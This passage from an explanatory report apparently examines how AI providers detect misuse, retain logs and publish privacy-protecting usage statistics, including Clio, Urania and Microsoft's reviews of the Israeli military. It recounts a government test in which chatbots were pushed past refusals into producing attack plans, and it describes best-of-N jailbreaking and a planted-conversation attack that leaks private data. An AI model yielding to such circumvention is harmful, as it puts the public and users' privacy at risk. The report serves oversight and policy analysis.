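An investigation can also start with a few ordinary-looking outputs and expand. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI started with AI-written social media posts and found a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work. Like Anthropic's cases, this is an operation that the company found and chose to report.

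### A covert test

A provider's count of bans leaves out the misuse it failed to catch. Covert testers can count the misses in their own tests because they know what they asked for. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced one. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and the other with firearms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, says that each plan took less than 12 hours and that the information was not new. A person might have needed weeks or months to assemble it.

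GAO randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and ran the experiment once with each, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Investigators checked the plans through research and surveillance, and consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

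Four runs are too few to estimate how often an attacker would succeed or to rank the companies, but they show that detecting a dangerous request was not enough to stop the testers. In every run, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, and the testers got around them with common techniques. A provider might have stopped them by examining everything that followed the first refusal. But it would have had less than 12 hours to do so, and a reviewer who saw the alert the next morning would have been too late.

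### Uses that look ordinary

A provider can easily recognise a request for ransomware from the text, or an instruction to extract a model's reasoning millions of times. Other forbidden uses look like ordinary work. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies. One unit had built a browser extension that harvested people's identities while disguised as a prayer-times tool. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software, which shares much of its code with harmless software.

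The dating apps were even harder to recognise from a single conversation. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for a legitimate companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in individual conversations. To detect the deception, a reviewer needed to know what the users had been told.

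The translated phone call described earlier is a more extreme case. The text does not reveal the call's purpose, so even a perfect classifier could not detect it, and the provider would have to work it out from context. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology, and now argues that the only safe way to offer the most powerful capabilities is through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked.

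A provider also loses context when people divide a project. If they spread it over several accounts, each account may look harmless, and the provider has to link them to see the whole project. When the work is split among several companies' models, no single company has the full record. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic shared what it knew with those companies, but it could do so only after becoming suspicious itself.

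Dividing work between providers can also make a strict provider's own figures misleading. The chikungunya platform began sending sensitive biology requests to models that were more likely to answer them. Claude would then have received fewer dangerous requests to refuse, which Anthropic could have mistaken for a fall in misuse.

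## Which usage records exist, and who may read them?

A provider can connect a series of harmless-looking requests only if it still has them. AI companies commonly delete ordinary API traffic after a month or two, and some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has answered.

The table gives the standard periods. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumers, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The figure for the Gemini API, which developers use to access Google's models, comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

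| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged content | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | No |
| Claude, business plans | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | As above | Only for the coding tool Claude Code, on approval |
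| Claude API | Up to 30 days | As above | On approval |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons | No |
| ChatGPT, business plans | Users or administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion | Longer if the law requires | Enterprise administrators set their own period |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most functions | Longer if the law requires or to prevent harm | On approval |
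| Gemini app (2025 terms) | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if chosen for human review | No |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff may review it | Not in the standard terms |
| Claude through Google Cloud | No prompt logging by default; up to 30 days for the strongest models | Longer for the strongest models | The default for older models |
| Claude through Amazon or Microsoft | 30 days for the strongest models; otherwise depends on the customer's settings and terms | Longer for the strongest models | Available for older models |

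An AI provider can keep a consumer's undeleted chats for longer than it keeps the millions of requests a company sends through an API. Retention periods also differ between functions of the same API. OpenAI keeps most API text for up to 30 days but lists no retention for its audio transcription and translation functions. If a military intelligence unit used these functions on an intercepted phone call, OpenAI would have no stored copy of the call to review, even if the unit had no special contract.

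OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention individually, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Anthropic also requires approval. Google Cloud customers have to change several settings themselves, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

Even a customer approved for zero data retention leaves records when it uses functions that require storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes uploaded files, batches of requests and its hosted agents from zero data retention. The agents' transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. A customer that wants to hide its activity could avoid these functions and run the agent software on its own machines.

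### Special rules for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention by default for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It has since extended this change to their successors, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds.

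Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

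The arrangements for cloud customers are less clear. Anthropic says that data from customers on Google Cloud stays there, but Google says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements may be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Google's systems.

Many businesses disliked the rule, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. In August it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described the move as a way to compete with Anthropic. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models in the meantime.

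Both systems let automated software look for patterns across stored conversations that the provider's employees cannot read. OpenAI can also impose stricter terms on particular customers after written notice.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, mainly when a system flags it |
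| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | On OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, flagged content only | OpenAI's reviewers |

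The two systems differ in who receives the alert. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns its category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes alerts going directly to the customer, whose own staff then handle them. Anthropic opened the system as a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service the cloud company runs the monitoring.

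Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know. But if the customer is breaking the rules, the alert goes to the violator, as it would if an arms maker used Claude to write fire-control software. Anthropic's ordinary classifiers could still block individual requests.

Google also has a separate category for its strongest models. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* place Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, under a section of the service terms for "Google Frontier Models".

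### What remains when the text is gone

Deleting a conversation leaves some records about it in place. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing information and other records that contain no customer content. Tax and accounting rules generally require companies to keep billing records for years.

Anthropic also keeps classifier results, even for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and it may keep the full text of these customers' flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI's exception is narrower. It keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

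Anthropic can keep the classifier scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years, but the conversations themselves for only two. For the remaining five years, it may have a score indicating possible weapons work but no conversation to check whether the score was right.

Customers can have their own records. Anthropic offers organisations a feed of account activity that goes back six years. OpenAI offers enterprise customers compliance logs, which it keeps for 30 days, and advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. An inspector with access to a customer's records might therefore find more than the provider has.

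Usage figures like those the Associated Press obtained on the Israeli military can show how much a system was used, but not for what purpose, long after the text is gone.

### Laws that favour deletion and laws that favour keeping

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which includes most prompts linked to a named account. Its purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The GDPR doesn't set a maximum number of days for keeping data, but its storage limitation rule requires the company to stop holding data in identifiable form once it no longer needs the data for those purposes. A provider can argue that detecting misuse is a legitimate purpose, but would find it hard to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case one turned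 out to matter.

People can also demand that a company erase their data. This right has exceptions, including for data that the company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. A provider therefore doesn't have to erase evidence of a serious breach just because the offender asks.

Contracts also require businesses to keep some data confidential. Anthropic's business customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. If another company starts storing such data, these businesses may also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. A law firm might be willing to let software scan its files but have no right to let Anthropic's employees read them.

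In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even if its normal policy is to delete it. Lawyers call this a litigation hold.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (Article 12). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

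These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The Act's logging rules will help only a little with the restrictions that matter most here, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The event logs it requires also need not contain every prompt and answer. The most detailed requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Such a log could show whether somebody had checked a match, which a record of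 prompts alone often could not.

### The New York Times case

A copyright lawsuit showed that a court can quickly override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced those articles, and worried that people who had used the chatbot to get around the paywall would delete their chats.

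On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Millions of people could therefore no longer rely on their deleted conversations or temporary chats disappearing within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

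The parties later agreed to end the order. Wang approved the agreement on 9 October, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, and to continue preserving logs from accounts connected with web domains the news publishers had identified.

By then the two sides were disputing a different set of records. The publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the case, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated. The publishers wanted the whole sample, partly because conversations that did not reproduce their work could also be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence.

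In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from all 20 million conversations and produce them, and in December she refused to reconsider. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the conversations protected it adequately.

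The dispute is a poor model for monitoring use. The publishers could look for copied journalism, but the order restricting access gave them no general right to search for weapons work or pass conversations to regulators. The dispute also shows that whether a company deletes conversations as promised depends on the law as well as on the company. Customers with zero data retention were better protected because OpenAI held no ordinary logs of their conversations to preserve.

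### Sealed hardware

Zero data retention still relies on the provider or host to discard text that it could have copied. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the data centre, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. Confidential computing tries to protect the decrypted prompt by using processors that keep part of their memory unreadable to other software on the machine, including the host's operating system.

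The user's device first checks a signed statement from the server's hardware about which software the server is running, a step called attestation. The device then encrypts the prompt so that only a sealed part of the server can decrypt it. The model runs inside that part, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves. Apple uses such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed it so that requests are discarded after they are answered and its own engineers cannot read them.

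Such a system is designed to prevent the provider from reading conversations. The provider may still see the time of a request, the amount of data and perhaps the account, but it cannot retrieve a suspicious conversation or give it to a court. Designers can put a classifier inside the sealed area to block forbidden requests or send out a short alert, but if the classifier misses something, nobody at the provider can find the mistake later by reading the text.

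### How long should providers keep records?

The most practical reason to delete records early is that a company cannot leak data it no longer has. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Governments also seek stored conversations. An official looking for a journalist's source, or for women seeking an illegal abortion, could use the same logs that help a provider find someone designing a weapon.

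People may also change what they ask if they think somebody is watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The effect could well be larger for chatbots, because people tell them far more about themselves than they reveal by opening an encyclopedia article.

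The case for longer retention is strongest for slow operations. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Suppose somebody works on a missile for 90 days and a former colleague alerts the provider ten days after the work ends. With 30-day logs, the provider could read records from only the last 20 days or so of the project. If the colleague waited another three weeks, all the ordinary logs of the project would be gone. Investigations by journalists and parliaments often begin much later.

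Keeping only flagged sessions for longer is a compromise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already use versions of it. It spares most customers the longer retention, but it preserves only what seemed suspicious at the time. The early sessions of a slow operation may contain nothing a classifier would flag, yet an investigator would most want to read them.

When customers control the storage of their usage records, the provider doesn't build up one enormous archive. This arrangement suits a hospital or bank that mainly fears an intruder or a runaway agent. It is much weaker for checking whether the customer itself obeys an end-use restriction, because the customer holds both the records and the keys.

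Providers could also freeze records on request. US law already lets the government require communications and remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once for another 90, while it seeks a court order or other legal process. Providers could do the same for a particular account after a credible tip, without keeping everyone else's conversations. But a freeze cannot recover anything the provider deleted before the tip arrived.

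## Can a provider report on use without exposing its users?

A regulator may want to know whether people have begun using a model to write drone software, but have no wish to read their conversations. The provider could publish counts, as a health ministry publishes case numbers without naming patients. But a person or a program has to go through the conversations to produce the counts, and a very small count can still identify a user.

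Anthropic has Claude do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio turns conversations into categories

Clio begins with a sample of conversations. A model answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out names and other private details. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of messages.

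Clio then converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Requests to polish a CV should end up in one group even if they share no words. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description. Another model removes any group whose description still reveals private information. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at a broad group such as writing assistance and work down to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy. The analyst sees the groups' descriptions and sizes but no conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

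Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to test Clio's accuracy. Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

Real conversations are messier than artificial ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each goes into only one group. About 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. The published accuracy applies only to questions about topics, not to questions such as whether Claude behaved badly.

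Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, which an outsider may be able to disrupt. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* by planting their own conversations among invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio. They knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom, but recovered the target's medical history from the published descriptions in up to 65% of cases.

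Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. It also gave the data from a recent project to a team at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. The risk probably depends on who the attacker is, since an intelligence service could plant far more conversations than a curious neighbour could.

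### What providers have published

The best-known use of this approach is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Earlier editions each relied on a seven-day sample, but for the latest, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations in the chat product and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. Documents and reports made up 15%, and guidance 11%. Personal use rose from around 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

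Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users, and has since published a narrower study of Claude's use in scientific research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions in that study, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of consumer conversations into categories chosen in advance. The most detailed of its five classifiers had 333 categories of work activity. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, National Review reported, while tutoring or teaching accounted for about 10% of all messages and programming for 4.2%. The share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, according to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary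 on the study's methods, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*.

Fixed categories are better than Clio's groups for measuring change. Two Clio runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group may grow from one report to the next because its boundaries changed. Anthropic also recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is. Clio's groups are more useful for finding uses that nobody thought to ask about.

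Percentages can also make a large amount of activity look negligible. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary by the United Nations University, puts the volume in mid-2025 at over 2.5 billion messages a day. A forbidden use that made up 0.01% of them would round to zero in most charts but amount to 250,000 messages a day.

### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

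Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a provider publishes. The provider adds enough random noise that any given result is nearly as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it. A reader therefore learns very little about whether that conversation was included, even if they already know a lot about the person who had it.

The formal definition is:

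Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the reporting method, x and x′ are two sets of data that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. When ε is 1 and δ is zero, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

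*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that has this guarantee. The system adds noise when it forms the groups and again when it counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a prepared list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the group's description. That model never sees a conversation, so a planted conversation cannot instruct it to reveal somebody else's secrets. Kairouz, who helped design the attack on Clio, also co-wrote *Urania*.

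Urania's privacy guarantee removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those found by a simplified version of Clio. Urania covered 72% of Clio's topics with the weakest privacy setting they tested, but less than 8% with the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that some types of conversation drop out systematically, though they could not determine which. Unusual uses are likely to be among them, and a regulator would often care most about those.

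Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. If someone has had 500 conversations with a chatbot, the guarantee is much weaker at hiding that they used it at all. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

Google has since used Urania on its own traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. They also excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They could still describe about 800 groups, from floor plans to football shirts, but the added noise kept them from precisely comparing how people worded their prompts. Other methods now offer formal guarantees, and *SHIP*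 (2026) compares five of them.

### Twenty accounts in a forbidden programme

Suppose twenty accounts belong to a secret missile programme. The provider publishes the number of accounts in each category of use, with an ε of 1 for each account. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution to each count. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the most that one account can change the counts in total, divided by ε.

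If each account counts once, in a single category, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The missile category, with twenty accounts, might show 19 or 22. If it would otherwise be empty, the reader can be fairly sure that it contains some accounts. The guarantee still holds because it protects each account separately, and the report gives only weak evidence about whether any particular account is one of the twenty.

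But people use chatbots for many things. If one account can add one to each of a hundred categories, the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 141. The missile category could then easily show 160 or a negative number, and its twenty accounts would be too few to distinguish from the noise. The provider could reduce the noise by counting each account only in its main category, but an engineer who mostly asks Claude to write emails would then count only as an email user.

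A minimum group size can hide the twenty missile engineers without any noise. If the minimum is 50 accounts, the provider drops their group. Anthropic sometimes merges groups that are too small instead, which might put the engineers in a larger group labelled "aerospace simulation".

Lowering the minimum to ten would help only if the sample contained enough of their conversations. Suppose each account had 100 conversations and the provider sampled one conversation in 400. It would pick up about five of the programme's 2,000 conversations, still too few. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, after the Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums should protect users better but will also hide larger programmes.

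Even a precise count depends on the classifier. As with misuse alarms, the innocent accounts it mislabels could far outnumber the twenty guilty ones.

The provider does not have to work under these limits. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that this exposed a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke the rules. Anthropic could therefore know about the missile programme even though its public report did not mention it.

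### What a regulator could learn from such reports

Aggregate reports are good at showing broad changes in use. A provider that can see a surge in tax questions the day before a deadline could probably tell a regulator that requests for drone flight software had doubled in a month. It could also report coordinated patterns from its safety investigations without naming the accounts. Stein and Dunlop point to a precedent in Britain, where card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the national statistics office. They also warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, which is a good reason for a regulator to ask for aggregate counts before requesting chat logs.

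A count of zero is much less informative. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behaviour, since errors or deliberate evasion could hide it, and that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A regulator tracking phishing could tolerate these limits, but one looking for attempts to make biological weapons could not, because a single success would be a disaster.

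The reports may also leave out the customers who matter most. The Economic Index covers API traffic only if it goes directly through Anthropic, so an army that uses Claude through a cloud company would not appear in those figures.

The provider also chooses the labels. The intercepted phone call from earlier would count as a translation in the Economic Index, which divides translations into work, personal use and coursework. Small changes in the wording of a question can also affect the results. If the provider asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. Outsiders cannot easily catch such errors, because they cannot read the conversations or rerun the analysis.

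A regulator could agree on the label categories in advance. It might define "flight-control software for armed drones", approve a set of test conversations and require every provider to report how its classifier performed on them. The figures would then be comparable between companies. Independent auditors could inspect the code and run it on conversations whose correct labels they knew. This would show that the method worked, but showing that the provider had applied it to all its traffic would also require some proof that the logs were complete.

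Outside researchers can ask questions that a provider would not. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford team found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, because it could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy.

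The researchers still depended on Anthropic at every step. It chose the partners, ran the queries and checked every group before handing over the results. In each study it altered or removed less than 5% of the groups, including those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Withholding those groups from the public is sensible, but a regulator would particularly want to see them. The researchers also had to test their questions on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The pilot excluded business and API customers. A law could remove some of this dependence, and Stein and Dunlop propose that regulators require companies to give vetted researchers access.

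Researchers can also bypass the provider by asking users for their data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. Before upload, software on each person's device removed names and contact details. Other academics can apply to use part of the collection, so they could classify the conversations again and compare the results with OpenAI's figures. This would help check reports about ordinary use, but people who use AI to develop missiles are unlikely to volunteer their histories.

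## What have cloud companies found when they investigated military customers?

Published usage statistics reveal little about armies, which often buy AI through a cloud company. Microsoft has given the fullest public account of a cloud company checking on such a customer. It investigated the Israel Ministry of Defense twice in 2025, and found no breach of its terms the first time but later found evidence that led it to switch off some of the Ministry's storage and AI services.

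### The first review

In February 2025, the Associated Press investigation described earlier linked Microsoft's Azure cloud to Israeli mass surveillance. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, a later AP story in Value the Markets, reports that the journalists had also seen internal Microsoft data tying several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

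After employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. Microsoft also acknowledged in the statement that it had sold AI services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

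Microsoft admitted that its reviewers could see neither software running on a customer's own servers nor the government cloud that other companies supplied to the Ministry. It added that militaries typically use their own surveillance software or buy it from defence companies. Even if that is true, an army can run its own surveillance software on rented storage.

### A store of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a segregated area of the cloud for the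 unit. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but on Azure it aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. Three intelligence sources said the military had used the store to plan airstrikes. Several sources defended the project, saying it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

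Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said after publication that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, and never had. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the Ministry Azure cloud services.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the American law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled certain Ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

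### What business records can prove

Microsoft, its lawyers and the consultants reviewed the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the Ministry's files. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation because it has promised them privacy. The evidence he described concerned the Ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

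Storage records show how much data a customer keeps and where, but not what the data is. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025. +972 Magazine equates this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which assumes a bitrate of about 128 kilobits per second. The same space would hold about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second. The reporters also could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

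Emails and engineering records can reveal more, because staff sometimes write down what a customer wants. One leaked document described daily contact with the unit. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, cites a Guardian report that Microsoft provided Israeli intelligence units with an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. Engineers who build a system with a customer are likely to learn more about its purpose than billing staff. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's staff were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily work it out once the unit told them it had audio files and had run out of space.

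| Allegation | What Microsoft's business records could show |
|---|---|
| The military kept a large amount of data in the Netherlands | Storage and billing records could show this directly |
| The data included recorded phone calls | Only if somebody had written it down |
| The calls came from mass surveillance of civilians | Only if somebody had written it down, though very heavy storage would make it more plausible |
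| The recordings helped to plan airstrikes | Probably nothing, unless the military had told Microsoft |

A supplier can stop selling a service on less proof than a criminal court would require. A specific allegation, records consistent with it and no convincing explanation from the customer can be enough. Microsoft gave the Ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, and has not reported receiving any such evidence. Microsoft relied on its ban on mass surveillance, and has announced no finding that the recordings contributed to airstrikes.

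Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore relied on journalists for that part of the evidence.

### Employees with foreign security clearances

The first review relied heavily on interviews, and some of the people who knew the most may not have spoken freely. IHRB writes that senior executives had to consider whether staff in Israel had concealed information when questioned. Some engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200.

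Microsoft has not publicly accused any employee of concealment, but it returned to the subject when it closed the investigation. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National (2026) reported on 5 June, left the September findings unchanged and announced five follow-up steps. One is to review how Microsoft oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.

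Governments normally forbid people with security clearances to share secrets with anyone who lacks one, which may include their own managers abroad and their company's lawyers. If an investigator asks a cleared engineer what a secret unit keeps on Azure, the engineer may have to choose between withholding the answer and breaking the law. An investigator who hears of no breach in dozens of interviews therefore cannot easily tell whether there was none or whether the people who knew of one had to keep quiet. Microsoft says it will continue to obey clearance laws and make sure its employees understand how to handle them.

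Microsoft will also strengthen its review of national security work before it signs a contract, and will periodically reconsider how its policies apply when a project or conflict changes. It will give staff more guidance on forbidden uses and more ways to raise concerns, which they can already do anonymously through an internal portal called Trusted Technology Review.

These changes might have led Microsoft to ask harder questions in 2021, when Unit 8200 was planning its move to Azure, but they don't let Microsoft see more of what a customer stores. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the investigators never examined the contents of the military data.

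### After the cut-off

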